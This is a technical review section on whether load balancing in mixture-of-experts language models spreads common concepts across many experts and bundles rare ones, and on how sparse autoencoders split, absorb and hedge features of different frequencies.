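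## Do trained experts split frequent concepts and bundle rare ones?

If the counting argument describes real models, the tokens of a common concept should be spread over more experts than those of a rare one, and rare concepts should share experts with many other concepts. Testing this requires comparing concepts of different frequencies in the same model. Most studies of expert specialisation instead make their concepts equally frequent, either in the training data or in the text sampled for measurement. These studies can still detect splitting or bundling, but can't show that frequency causes it.

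### Synthetic data with known groups

In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) trained small mixtures on artificial data for which they knew how the work should be divided among experts. They fitted 16 experts to 10,000 points drawn from six groups. Each group was a separate cloud in ten dimensions, with its own linear rule for predicting a number from a point's position. Each group represents a concept, and every point belongs to exactly one group. The router is soft, so all 16 experts contribute to each prediction, weighted by the router's probabilities.

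Some runs included a penalty on unequal usage, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the experts' average usage and equal usage. The penalty is zero when all experts are used equally. Usage is summarised by the effective number of experts, 1/Σᵢρᵢ², where ρᵢ is expert i's average share of the router's probability. This number is 16 when all experts have equal shares and 1 when one expert receives all the probability.

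| True group sizes | Effective number of groups | Effective experts, no penalty | Effective experts, λ = 0.1 | Successful runs, no penalty | Successful runs, λ ≥ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 6.09 | 7.0 | 100% | 25–45% |
| Skewed | 3.79 | 3.82 | 5.4 | 85% | 25–45% |

Without a load-balancing penalty, the surplus experts went unused, and Candocia and colleagues could delete all but about six without losing accuracy. Strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

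This is good evidence that a balancing penalty spreads a group over more experts than necessary. With 16 equally used experts, each gets 6.25% of the points. The five largest groups in the skewed data each made up between 7.4% and 38.9% of the points, so all of them had to be split, the largest across at least seven experts. When the groups were equal in size, each made up 16.7% and had to be split across at least three.

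The test could not detect bundling of rare groups because it had no usable rare group. The sixth group in the skewed data had a frequency of one in a million, so only about one in a hundred samples of 10,000 points would contain it. The deletion test also can't distinguish exact duplicates from experts that divide a group between them. It keeps the experts with the largest weights, so when the weights are nearly equal, it may delete every expert that serves some group.

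The failed runs are harder to interpret. If four of the equal groups had three experts each and the other two had two each, the effective number of experts would be 15.4 and no expert would serve two groups. The counting argument therefore doesn't explain the failures, which may come from a harder optimisation problem. The penalties were also strong compared with those used in language models. For six equal groups with one expert each, even λ = 0.1 adds 0.098 to the loss, while the standard balancing loss with α = 0.01 would add 0.017.

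### Tasks and languages with equal weight

*Routing in Gradient Space* uses real text, in five mixtures of five to eight classification tasks. In one group of experiments, the experts were small trainable adapters inside frozen language models, with eight per layer and four active. The paper measures each expert's "gradient-mass purity", which is the share of the total size of its training gradients that comes from the task contributing the most.

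Balancing losses made the loads more even but barely changed purity. Rewarding the router for grouping examples whose gradients point the same way raised purity and improved accuracy by 1.10 percentage points over training on the task loss alone. The paper explains the difference with the example of a router that picks experts at random, whose loads are perfectly even even though its choices carry no information about the task.

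The training loss gave every task equal weight, so this experiment doesn't test whether experts treat common and rare tasks differently. Purity would reveal an expert that mixes tasks, but it can't reveal splitting, because two experts dominated by the same task would both score well. The design also limits how pure an expert can be. If the router selects all eight experts equally often, each works on half the examples, and with five tasks of equal size, no task can supply more than 40% of an expert's examples. Purity measured by gradients can be higher, since the router's weights and gradient sizes vary.

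The *MoE Routing Testbed* uses domains of equal size so that balancing would not conflict with specialisation. Its training text comes in equal parts from Wikipedia in eight languages, chosen mostly for their different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The basic model has a single MoE layer with 32 experts and four active per token, so each language can have four experts of its own under equal load.

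The testbed uses two measures:

- **Routing purity** is (1/E) Σᵢ max_d (fᵢᵈ/fᵢ), where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and fᵢᵈ is the part of that share from language d. It is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its main language, averaged over experts. With eight languages it runs from 1/8 to 1.
- **Expert utilization** is Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/E), with the fᵢ scaled to add up to 1. It equals 1 when loads are equal. Four experts with loads of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would score 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

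Digits, names and punctuation occur in every language, so the researchers computed purity only on the tokens that a small classifier could confidently assign to a language, which were about half of the total. For comparison, they trained a model whose router had to send these tokens to the four experts reserved for their language. This model predicted text better than any of their models with a fully learned router.

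Giving each concept its own expert can improve prediction when concepts are equally common and there are as many experts as concepts. Across 98 learned configurations, a combined score for purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss, so models that did well on both tended to predict better. Stronger balancing raised utilization but lowered purity, and balancing over more sequences made this tradeoff less severe.

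In this design, purity can detect splitting as well as bundling. Every language-specific token needs four different experts, so if all 32 experts are pure, each language must have exactly four. If some languages were more frequent than others, purity would no longer reliably detect splitting, because a common language could fill a dozen pure experts while several rare ones shared the rest.

The paper's variations keep the languages equally common. One drops a language, leaving seven for 32 experts. Although 32 doesn't divide evenly by seven, every expert could still be pure, because generic tokens don't count towards purity and can fill an expert's remaining capacity. Another variation makes the experts smaller and more numerous while activating the same fraction of them. There, the models with the best validation loss had less even loads. Since the languages were still equally common, something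 other than concept frequency must also be able to make equal load hurt performance.

The researchers also trained the 98 configurations on Dolma3, a public training mix with natural imbalances. The correlation between validation loss and the testbed score shrank to −0.28. Uneven concept frequencies might explain this if they bring back the conflict that the testbed removes. But small models also give noisy results on such a mix, and computing purity on Dolma3 requires first choosing a list of domains.

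### How much does the expert reveal about the domain?

*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* uses a measure that doesn't need an ideal assignment. Routing mutual information is

I = H(expert) − H(expert given domain)

and it shows how much the choice of expert depends on the domain. It is zero if all domains use the experts in the same proportions. With seven equally weighted domains, its maximum is log₂7, or 2.8 bits, reached when the expert always identifies the domain.

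The researchers further trained the released OLMoE model under different balancing methods, first on a mix of six domains and then on code alone. They then fed each model the same amount of held-out text from all seven domains, 256 passages of 4,096 tokens each. The table gives the mutual information as a percentage of its maximum, averaged over layers. The load columns give the busiest expert's load divided by the average expert's load, measured on the kind of text the model was last trained on.

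| Balancing method | Busiest load, mixed text | Information | Busiest load, code only | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 7.5% | 6.71 | 7.3% |
| Balancing loss, α = 0.01 | 1.88 | 6.9% | 5.42 | 5.9% |
| Bias, fixed steps | 1.34 | 7.5% | 1.51 | 4.0% |
| Bias, steps proportional to the error | 1.07 | 7.5% | 1.11 | 4.0% |

On the mixed text, the bias methods made loads nearly equal without losing any information about the domain. Equal load also doesn't explain why the information was so low. With 64 experts and seven equally common domains, each domain could have nine experts to itself, which would bring the measure close to 100%. A more likely reason is that much of the routing depends on properties that all seven domains share, such as grammar and punctuation, so even an expert that handled only commas would score close to zero.

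The code-only phase is an extreme case of a frequent concept. Without balancing, the busiest expert in a layer processed on average about 84% of the code tokens. Equal load forced the router to spread code over all 64 experts, and the information fell by almost half. According to the paper, about half of that fall came from code itself and the rest from the other domains, where the same biases made the use of experts more similar.

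This is direct evidence of splitting in a language model, although "code" is far broader than the concepts in the counting argument. When the researchers set the biases to zero after training, perplexity fell by 1.8% on code and by slightly more than 2% on the earlier mix, so the router's own choices were slightly better than the balanced ones.

Bundling also appears to harm performance. After the code phase, the models with biases had a perplexity of 6.28 on the earlier mix, compared with 6.07 for the model without balancing. The paper suggests that the biases sent code to experts specialised in other domains, and that training on it overwrote some of what those experts had learned. This is plausible, but the researchers did not trace the difference to particular experts.

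The measure averaged over all domains with equal weight, so it couldn't have shown whether common domains were split across experts more than rare ones in the mixed phase. Reporting H(expert given domain) for each domain, next to its share of the training text, would have come closer to showing this.

According to *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, OLMoE's developers also looked for specialisation in their model and found that some experts received almost all the tokens from certain domains or vocabulary items, while others received far fewer than they would under uniform routing. This shows that some concepts aren't split, but the experts may not be monosemantic, since an expert can receive every occurrence of a word and still process mostly other words.

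OLMoE is poorly suited to studying splitting, because very few concepts exceed its ceiling of 12.5% of tokens per expert. The developers suspect that their balancing loss limits specialisation. They may still be right, but testing this would require comparing these figures with those from an otherwise identical model trained with a weaker balancing loss.

### Does the router learn to ignore common properties?

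Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, describe a way in which a balancing loss could cause splitting. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who introduced the bias rule.) They write each token's vector as h = μ + ξ, where μ is a part common to all tokens and ξ varies from token to token with an average of zero. The argument then has three steps:

1. When router scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. Each expert's probability is about 1/E, plus 1/E times the gap between its score and the average score.
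2. In the average over all tokens, ξ cancels out. An expert's average probability then differs from 1/E only if the router's score for μ favours or disfavours that expert.
3. A loss that pushes every average probability towards 1/E therefore pushes the router to give μ the same score for all experts. A constant added to every score doesn't change their order, so μ no longer affects the routing.

The proof covers only a direction present on every token, but the same calculation works for a concept that adds a direction v to a share p of tokens. If nothing offsets it, the penalty for scoring v differently across experts is proportional to p². The pressure to ignore a concept would then be 640,000 times as strong for one on 8% of tokens as for one on 0.01%.

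The router can still favour one expert for a common concept if it steers enough other tokens away from that expert, because the loss constrains only the sum of the router's preferences for all concepts, each weighted by its frequency. This constraint approximates the equation for expert loads in the counting argument. As in that argument, the router can either split a common concept across experts or leave room for it on one expert.

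Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in several released models, using 16 passages of web text. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the vectors of different tokens became more alike in deeper layers. The router's scores did not become similar to the same degree, because the router responded less to the direction the vectors shared. In Trinity-Mini-Base and Moonlight 16B, which they class as trained without a balancing loss, the router did not suppress the shared direction.

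The comparison is weak evidence that the balancing loss was responsible. The developers of gpt-oss-20b and Trinity used different optimisers, and in Trinity the tokens' vectors did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The technical report for the Trinity family also describes a balancing loss within each sequence, so Trinity may have been trained with one. Wang and colleagues did not train models to separate these causes.

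If routing didn't depend on a common concept, that concept's tokens would go to different experts according to their other properties, which would split the concept. The measurement doesn't show that this happened to any nameable concept, because a direction shared by most tokens in a passage may not correspond to one, and nobody tracked which experts received a particular concept's tokens.

Wang and colleagues also review several studies that provide contrary evidence. These studies found that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain, while the remaining experts respond to particular domains. Such a group might handle common content without spreading it across many experts. However, the studies used short test questions, and expert loads on such questions can be far less equal than over the training mix.

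### Cleaner neurons and narrow labels

Herbst and colleagues' results support a more optimistic view of experts. They tested neurons in 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX elements, and properties of code and ordinary text. For each concept, they collected up to 5,000 tokens, about half of them examples of the concept, and trained a simple classifier to detect it from only a few neurons. In MoE models, they used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert being tested.

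A single neuron in the best expert often detected a concept almost perfectly, whereas single neurons in dense models often did poorly. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, beat a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 6%, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates 25%.

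This test would not have detected experts splitting or bundling concepts. Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples removes any difference in frequency between concepts. Reporting only the best expert for each concept leaves out how many others also handle it, and an expert whose neurons each respond to one concept can still handle many concepts. Choosing the best result may also favour MoEs, because OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from (64 in each of 16 layers), while a dense model has one network per layer.

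To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues took the 20 texts on which an expert's router-weighted output peaked most strongly and had a language model write a one-sentence label from them. A second language model then used the label to judge whether each text in a set activated the expert. Ten of the texts did, and ten activated other experts in the same layer instead. Most labels got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time.

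Some of these labels are very narrow. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and one in OLMoE to the rules of role-playing games. The counting argument implies that such a label can't describe most of the tokens an expert processes. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes 6.25% of all tokens, and far less of ordinary text is about Iranian geography. Unless this expert receives very few tokens, almost all of them must be about something else.

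So the narrowest labels are indirect evidence of bundling, because they describe only the texts on which an expert contributes most. The rest of its tokens may or may not have anything in common.

Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may contribute little, since its output may be close to zero. Balancing losses depend on how often an expert is selected, not on the size of its output. An expert could therefore fill out its share with tokens it barely changes and still be monosemantic in its effect on the model. This would answer the counting argument, but testing it would require measuring what share of an expert's total output comes from tokens that fit its label.

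The researchers checked whether the labels predict routing on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model wrote 20 prompts that should activate the expert and make it promote a particular word, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word. When the prompts were written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

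Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because OLMoE selects only eight of its 64 experts. Any selected expert is likely to be among the eight largest contributors, and an expert chosen at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The contrast between the two sets of prompts still shows that text fitting the label tends to reach the expert. But the prompts don't test whether the tokens that reach the expert fit the label, which is what matters for bundling.

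Another measurement did use natural, skewed frequencies. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar words, varying the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000. They then compared the clusters each expert promoted with the average for its layer across a million tokens. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more when the clusters were narrow. The researchers conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

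Part of this pattern would arise anyway, because merging categories can never increase the measured difference between two distributions. The score also can't distinguish one specialty from several, because an expert with two unrelated specialties would still differ clearly from the average. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

### Toy models with equal frequencies

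*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* uses a cleaner setting, in which models compress a list of artificial features into a few dimensions and then rebuild it. Each feature is present independently with the same probability. In one comparison, a dense model had 20 dimensions for 100 features, and three MoEs divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and 20 experts, respectively. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension.

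Part of the improvement came from storing fewer features. The dense model stored more features than it had dimensions, while the MoEs stored about one per dimension. The dense model also had lower reconstruction error, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. An expert can therefore have less superposition even when the layer leaves out many features.

The paper also counted how many features each expert represented cleanly in 100 models with ten experts each. With ordinary random initialisation, 461 of the 1,000 experts had none, 387 had one and 152 had two or more. So over a quarter of the experts with any clean feature had more than one, even though all features were equally frequent.

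In some experiments, the features differed in importance, meaning how heavily their errors counted in the loss. Experts tended to represent the most important features cleanly and leave out or mix the others. Importance doesn't affect how many inputs carry a feature, so an important feature adds no more to an expert's load than an unimportant one. These experiments therefore can't show what equal load does to frequent features, even though errors on a frequent feature, like those on an important one, add more to the average loss. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its first set of models used a balancing loss.

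The setup would suit this question well because the researchers can see exactly which features each expert stores. They could make the r-th feature's probability proportional to 1/r and train with and without a balancing loss. If the counting argument matters in practice, the loss should make several experts store copies of the common features.

### Tests that would vary frequency

None of these studies compares common and rare concepts to see whether common ones have near-duplicate experts and rare ones share mixed experts. Lasy and colleagues describe an expert for both preprocessor instructions and spices, which is a good example of bundling but doesn't show that frequency caused it.

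One test would make the languages in the testbed unequal. Suppose one language supplies 70% of the text, the other seven supply about 4.3% each, and half of each language's tokens are specific to it. The common language's specific tokens then make up 35% of the text. Each token goes to four experts, and each expert takes 12.5% of all tokens, so these specific tokens fill 35 × 4 / 12.5 = 11.2 experts and need at least 12. The other seven languages need four experts each, or 28 in total. Equal load would therefore rule out a separate set of experts for every language, because that would take 40 experts and the layer has only 32.

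Without equal load, four experts per language would still be possible. The counting argument therefore implies that stronger balancing will reduce purity more in this mix than in the equal one, because the common language will gain experts and the rare languages will share theirs. Repeating the experiment with a different common language would separate the effect of frequency from the peculiarities of a particular language, such as Thai.

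A second test would use ordinary text and finer concepts. The concepts would need to be ones that software can tag reliably, such as particular words, punctuation in particular roles and grammatical constructions, with frequencies from about 10% down to 0.001%. The researcher would record which experts process each concept's tokens in a sample that matches the training mix, then compare H(expert given concept) across concepts and, across experts, the share of each expert's tokens that its most common concepts cover.

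Even if more frequent concepts are spread across more experts, equal load may not be the cause. Common concepts also occur in more varied contexts, which a router might reasonably send to different experts. Testing whether equal load is responsible requires at least two models that differ only in how strongly training balanced their expert loads. Each expert in these models should also be limited to a small share of the tokens, closer to the 1.6% in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* than the 12.5% in OLMoE, so that more of the common concepts have to split across experts.

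Researchers could look for near-duplicate experts by rerouting a common concept's tokens from one expert that handles the concept to another. If the two experts are interchangeable, the prediction loss should hardly change, whereas rerouting the tokens to an unrelated expert should raise it. A large rise in both cases would mean that the experts divide the concept into meaningful parts, which researchers might then be able to label separately.

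## Do sparse autoencoders also treat frequent and rare concepts differently?

Sparse autoencoders often cover a common concept with several latents and a rare one with none, even though they have no equal-load target. This happens because the training objective averages reconstruction error and a penalty for active latents over all tokens, so a small reduction in loss per token on a common concept can outweigh a large one on a rare concept.

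### What an extra latent is worth

One more latent lowers the average loss by the amount it saves on each token where it helps, multiplied by the share of tokens where it helps. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "inside a quotation", which applies to 8% of tokens, and none for closing brackets in LaTeX, which make up 0.01%. Each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss.

The quotation concept comes in two equally common variants, say speech and titles. The model represents them as a + d and a − d, where a has length 1 and d is perpendicular to it with length 0.2, so the two vectors are about 23 degrees apart. The SAE has one latent pointing along a and room for one more. The existing latent misses d, which leaves a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 for either variant. The vector for closing brackets also has length 1, and no latent covers it, so its squared error is 1.

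| Use of the extra latent | Error removed per token | Extra activity charge per token | Share of tokens | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the two kinds of quotation | 0.04 | 0 | 8% | 0.0032 |
| Cover closing brackets | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |

Splitting the common concept would remove about 36 times as much total error as covering the brackets, although covering the brackets would remove 25 times as much error per token. Splitting would still remove slightly more error overall if the two kinds of quotation were only 4 degrees apart.

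The activity penalty also affects how the SAE splits the concept. The SAE could use the latent for one kind of quotation on both kinds and add a second latent for the difference between them. That would also remove the error, but half of the quotation tokens would then activate two latents. The extra penalty of 0.1 on 4% of tokens is 0.004, which is more than the 0.0032 saved. Two narrow latents, one for each kind, give a lower loss, so the dictionary ends up with no latent for quotations in general.

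Each further split of a concept usually reduces the loss by less than the one before, so common concepts don't take up the whole dictionary. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents for the 100,000 concepts in the Zipf example, a concept's first latent removes 96% of its squared error, and n latents leave 4% divided by n. If we ignore the penalty on active latents, we minimize the loss by assigning each latent in turn to the concept where it reduces the loss most. The table compares this allocation with the 100,000 equally loaded experts from the earlier calculation.

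| | 100,000 latents | 100,000 equally loaded experts |
|---|---|---|
| Units for the most common concept | 63 | at least 8,272 |
| Concepts with more than one unit | about 2,000 | at least 8,271 |
| Concepts with exactly one unit, all their own | about 94,100 | 0 |
| What happens to the rarest concepts | about 3,900 have no latent | 91,729 are too rare to fill an expert |

The SAE column depends on the made-up figure of 4%. If concepts varied more internally, the first latent for each would leave more error, and the SAE would use more latents to split concepts. A concept with no variants would get one latent however common it was. The expert column depends only on token counts, so a common concept would need thousands of experts even if it had no variants.

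Real SAEs show diminishing returns overall as they gain latents. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors that each represent the abstract of a scientific paper. The error was proportional to a power of the number of latents, with exponents from −0.12 to −0.18, so doubling the number of latents reduced the error by only 8–12%.

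### Splitting in larger dictionaries

*Feature splitting* happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic first described it in 2023, in a one-layer language model. Their example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), one of the three responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

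Common tokens gave similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes several latents that were active only on apostrophes, including one for words like "they'll" and another for words like "don't". A person could name each of these uses. Whether this counts as splitting depends on how broad a concept the researcher starts with, as it does with experts for different uses of the comma.

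In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes that had no match in the same region of the smallest.

Leask and colleagues developed a way to separate these two uses of extra latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it novel. The error rose when the smaller SAE already represented the information, because it was then added twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller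 SAE. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarize the result of this work by saying that when the dictionary doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE are novel. Even with no splitting, half of the larger dictionary would match latents in the smaller one, so at most half could be novel. The novel third is therefore two thirds of the *added* latents, so most of the added capacity doesn't go to splitting. The remaining third of the added latents went to concepts that the smaller SAE already covered.

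That is still far more than the 4% in the Zipf calculation. Real concepts may vary more internally than the calculation assumed, or the SAE may be reducing latent activity as well as error. Leask and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but each coloured shape activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. A "blue square" latent adds no information to "blue" and "square", but it lowers the activity penalty whenever a blue square occurs, so latents for common combinations reduce the total penalty most.

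The figure of a third is based on the latents' directions and not on how often they are active, so it doesn't show that the extra latents went mainly to common concepts. It also depends on the similarity threshold, since a higher threshold would class more latents as novel.

### How common must a concept be to get a latent?

Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and found the five most active latents. Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

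Common concepts almost always had their own latent, while most rare ones did not. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that were ever active. The largest SAE had only about 12 million of these, so its threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the curves showing the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. They inferred that a dictionary would have to have about a billion active latents to include one for a concept found once in a billion tokens.

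The threshold resembles the one in the counting argument but is less strict. Equal load means that a concept rarer than 1/E can't fill one of E experts. The SAE's objective doesn't rule out a latent for a concept below the threshold, and the chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually with its frequency.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tentatively suggests that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. If the concept of rank r has frequency C/r, the rarest concept in a dictionary that covers the N most common ones has frequency C/N. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would then reach concepts ten times rarer. The marginal-value calculation has the same scaling, because a constant 96% of its latents go to covering further concepts.

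Low value is one possible reason why rare concepts lack latents. Another is that an SAE may see too few examples of a rare concept to learn it. The model itself may also represent rare concepts less clearly. Because the SAEs and Sonnet learned from similar text, Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training data or in Sonnet's mattered. Sonnet had learned some of the concepts for which they found no latents. For example, it could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them.

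*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that SAEs should find the same latents each time researchers train them, uses artificial clusters whose frequencies imitate those of language. Almost all the latents went to the most common clusters. The data didn't come from a language model, so the result can't be explained by a model having learned rare concepts poorly. But rare clusters still supply fewer examples, so the result fits both of the other explanations.

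A frequent concept doesn't always get its own latent either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for latents for the first letter of a word, a property nearly every word has. In one type of SAE, when fewer than about 50 latents were active per token, the latents closest to a letter were active on only 9–70% of the tokens beginning with it. No other latent covered the remaining tokens, so these SAEs had no real latent for the letter.

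Perhaps a word's first letter contributes too little to its vector. In the quotation example, each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. A property whose vector is shorter than about 0.32 has a squared length below 0.1, so a separate latent for it would add more to the loss than it removed on every token with that property. The more frequent the property, the more the latent would increase the loss.

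### Absorption and hedging

Splitting can also leave a general latent in place but make it unreliable. In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples of that concept because a narrower latent activates in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found the effect in every language-model SAE they tested.

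Their main example comes from Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", which activated a separate latent instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter. Someone relying on the label "starts with S" would not know that "short" was an exception.

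Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, a general concept, corresponding to "starts with S", is present on 25% of inputs. A narrower concept, corresponding to "short", is present on 5%, always together with the general one. Each concept has a vector of length 1.

1. If each latent is active whenever its concept is present, the 5% of inputs with both concepts activate two latents and another 20% activate one. Average activity is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30.
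2. The direction of the narrower latent can instead include the general concept. The general latent then stays inactive on those 5% of inputs, and average activity falls to 0.25.

Both versions rebuild every input perfectly, so reconstruction accuracy does not favor the cleaner one. The saving of 0.05 equals the frequency of the narrower concept. A trained SAE learned the version with absorption, but when the concepts occurred independently, it learned one clean latent for each.

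The exact saving depends on the length of the narrower latent's direction, which the proof allows to be longer than the others. If all directions have length 1, that latent needs an activation of √2 to represent both concepts, so the saving per token is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, instead of 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, in which absorption is still favoured.

Frequency affects how strongly training favours absorption, but absorbing even a very rare concept lowers the loss once that concept has a latent. Larger dictionaries have latents for a greater number of narrow concepts, so absorption has more chances to occur. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports the same trend.

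Some general latents stay active alongside narrower ones. O'Neill and colleagues found families with one frequent "parent" latent and several rarer "children", typically five to seven latents in all. However, they searched for latents that are often active together, so they would have missed a child that had fully replaced its parent.

In *feature hedging*, the related concept has no latent of its own, so the SAE mixes some of that concept's direction into a latent for something that often occurs with it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups hedging with splitting and absorption among the documented failures of SAEs.

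Suppose an SAE has a latent for "in a LaTeX formula" but none for closing brackets, which make up a tenth of the tokens in formulas. The vector for closing brackets has length 1, and the formula latent has the same activation on every formula token. If the latent's direction contains c times the bracket vector, the average squared error from brackets is 0.9c² + 0.1(1 − c)². This is lowest at c = 0.1, where the error is 0.09, compared with 0.10 at c = 0. The SAE therefore reduces its error slightly by adding a small multiple of the bracket vector to its reconstruction of every formula token, including those that are not brackets.

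If brackets made up half of the tokens in formulas, c would be 0.5 and the error would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. So a missing concept distorts a related latent more when it accompanies that latent's concept more often. A larger dictionary can stop this hedging by giving brackets their own latent. But because these brackets always occur in formulas, the new latent could absorb the formula concept.

### Does absorption rise with frequency?

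Jin and colleagues developed a training penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept. The penalty sums activity over a whole batch, so it affects frequent concepts more strongly. To check that it also worked for rare ones, they compared concept frequency with absorption rate in a 2026 test on Gemma 2 2B, using 26 concepts from "starts with A" to "starts with Z".

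Absorption rose weakly with frequency. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was 0.301 (p = 0.135). The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders, was 0.403 (p = 0.041). The absorption rate was below 10% for rare letters such as Q, J and X.

With only 26 letters, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is about −0.10 to 0.62, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Jin and colleagues treat the result mainly as evidence that absorption is not greater for rare concepts, and it supports that claim better than the claim that absorption rises with concept frequency.

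The test also uses the frequency of the letter, whereas the saving in the toy model depends on the frequency of the narrower concept, here a word like "short". A letter can be common because a few very common words start with it or because many rare ones do, and these cases may not lead to the same amount of absorption. A more direct test would check whether common words are absorbed more often than rare ones.

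It is also unclear whether the SAE in this test used the new penalty, because the paper gives only the SAE's basic architecture. If it did, the penalty would have reduced absorption most for common letters and could have hidden part of a real trend.

Changing the training objective had a much clearer effect. Jin and colleagues trained each type of SAE five times on the same text, so concept frequencies were the same. The mean absorption rate was 19.1% for a standard SAE, 6.6% with their penalty and 3.6% for Bussmann and colleagues' design. That design trains nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must rebuild the vector without using the larger ones. General latents therefore have to work even when no narrower latent is available to take over. This design rebuilt the vectors slightly less well than the standard SAE, whereas the penalty did not make reconstruction worse.

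### How far does the comparison with experts go?

Equally loaded experts and SAE latents can both end up with several units for a common concept and none reserved for a rare one, but for different reasons. Each expert has a quota, so a common concept must spread over several experts whether or not this improves prediction. An SAE uses another latent for a common concept only if doing so lowers the loss. Unless the SAE's design imposes quotas on latents, one latent can be active thousands of times as often as another.

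SAEs and MoE routers also differ in what happens to rare concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that an SAE with too few latents can either leave some concepts out or, if it has to cover them all, give several to one latent. An SAE can leave a rare concept in its reconstruction error, but an MoE router normally can't leave one out, even without an equal-load target, because every token must go to some expert. An SAE may also describe a rare concept indirectly. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify.

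SAEs can also combine concepts, but for a different reason. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an SAE can reduce its error by combining concepts that often occur together. Lasy and colleagues' interference argument for experts instead favours combining concepts that rarely occur together. An SAE might therefore combine preprocessor instructions with other properties of C++ code, while an expert might combine them with spices.

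Splitting in SAEs shows that common concepts can take up several units without any quota. It therefore isn't evidence that equal load causes splitting in MoE models, and if anything it makes such evidence harder to interpret. Experts also learn by reducing an average loss over tokens, so a second expert for a common concept might be worthwhile even without load balancing.

We might also expect experts to split concepts less than latents do when load balancing doesn't force a split. A latent has only one direction, so it can't represent both quoted speech and quoted titles exactly, and a second latent removes the remaining error. An expert is a whole network, so it can produce different outputs for the two by itself. How much a second expert would add depends on whether the first has enough capacity for all the variants, which we can't determine from SAE results.

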